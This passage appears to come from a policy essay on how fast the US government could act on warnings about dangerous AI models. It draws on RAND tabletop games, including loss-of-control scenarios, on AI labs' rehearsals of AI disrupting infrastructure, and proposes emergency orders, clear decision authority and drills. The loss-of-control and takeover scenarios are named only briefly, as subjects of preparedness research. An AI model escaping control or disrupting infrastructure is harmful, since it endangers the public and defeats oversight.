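In another game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players asked above all for fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later exercise on biological risks to propose monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and improving early warning of outbreaks.

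RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* provides the clearest finding about speed, based on seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, some of them former federal officials, faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and job losses, followed by physical attacks on AI facilities. They struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond usefully. State and local officials were often the first to face the problem but lacked clear communication with federal agencies. The same weakness could slow warnings filed under California's law, because those warnings go to a state office first.

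RAND has also collected observations from 26 games about loss of control, including scenarios called "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". Its *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* treats playbooks, or prepared instructions for particular crises, as one of the main things a government would need.

These games are good at revealing disagreements and missing plans, but they can't measure response time. In two hours, players can decide to "have experts test the model", but they don't have to find the experts, get them into a secure building or wait for the results. Players also know they are in a crisis, whereas a real official would first have to recognise that an email from a developer was the start of one.

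AI companies rehearse too. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were working through scenarios in which AI disrupts power, water or banking. Part of the planning is about how to explain events to Congress afterwards. It would help if the officials who would receive the first call took part, since a company and the government could each expect the other to act first.

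### Would preparation make weeks enough?

Part of the case for preparation is that governments have moved quickly when a plan was already written. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the AI policy blogger gabsherm, gives three American examples. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, working largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. Surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

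Those examples support advance drafting, but they also show its limits. The cyber law took more than a year to pass after the hack, and it did not settle what counts as a reportable incident. The PATRIOT Act shows that a prepared text can include measures that a calmer legislature would have narrowed or rejected. An emergency order for AI should therefore be short, cover one model or one kind of use, and lapse within days unless an official with authority renews it.

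Winter and Bullock argue more broadly in *Radical Optionality* that building a competent government office takes so long that a government which waits for clear evidence of danger will probably be too late. They would therefore spend public money now on testers, information channels and flexible rules, while placing few burdens on companies. This should appeal even to people who, like Winter and Bullock, expect AI to do far more good than harm. If the danger never comes, the government will have wasted some money but won't have held back the industry.

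The opposing view is that officials would spend the weeks arguing anyway. The last-minute dispute over President Trump's executive order on frontier models caused a 12-day delay, which a better draft would not have prevented. Transformer reported that in June, Treasury and Commerce officials, several White House offices and business leaders were among those trying to influence the decision on Anthropic's models. Each could delay the others, and it wasn't obvious whose view should prevail.

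Governments can reduce such disputes by deciding in advance who has authority, as well as preparing the paperwork. The president could name one official to decide on urgent warnings, and a deputy for when that person is away. Other agencies would have 24 hours to object, and an objection would go to the president instead of stopping the process. The official might still make a bad decision, but everyone would know who had made it and how to get it changed.

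Doubts about the evidence are harder to remove in advance, but officials can at least agree what evidence they need for each measure. A developer's own report might be enough to justify guarding the model's weights better and starting government tests. Limiting a release to trusted users might require the testers to repeat the result and show that older models can't do the same. The government should have to persuade a judge before it can keep a model off the market for months. With rules like these, officials can act before resolving every doubt, and a false alarm inconveniences the developer for a few days.

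Officials could probably absorb a cyber warning and act on it within two or three weeks, because testers can repeat the result quickly and officials can easily reverse the first measures. Biology is harder because the tests are slower and fewer people can judge them, though officials could still secure the model in the same time. A response within weeks seems least likely for automated research. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.55 in the eleven weeks that METR needed, before anyone had confirmed the speed-up. Officials would have to act on the company's own doubts, or have evaluators inside the company collecting the data before any warning arrived.

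A realistic drill could show how long the American system takes to act on a warning. Late on a Friday, a developer would send a mock notice about a model it had already released to the officials who would receive a real one. The officials would know to expect a drill that year, but not when. An observer would record when somebody read the notice, when cleared testers got access to the model, when an official with authority saw their results, and when that official approved or refused a mock order. The government could then see where the process stalled and what to fix before repeating the drill the following quarter.
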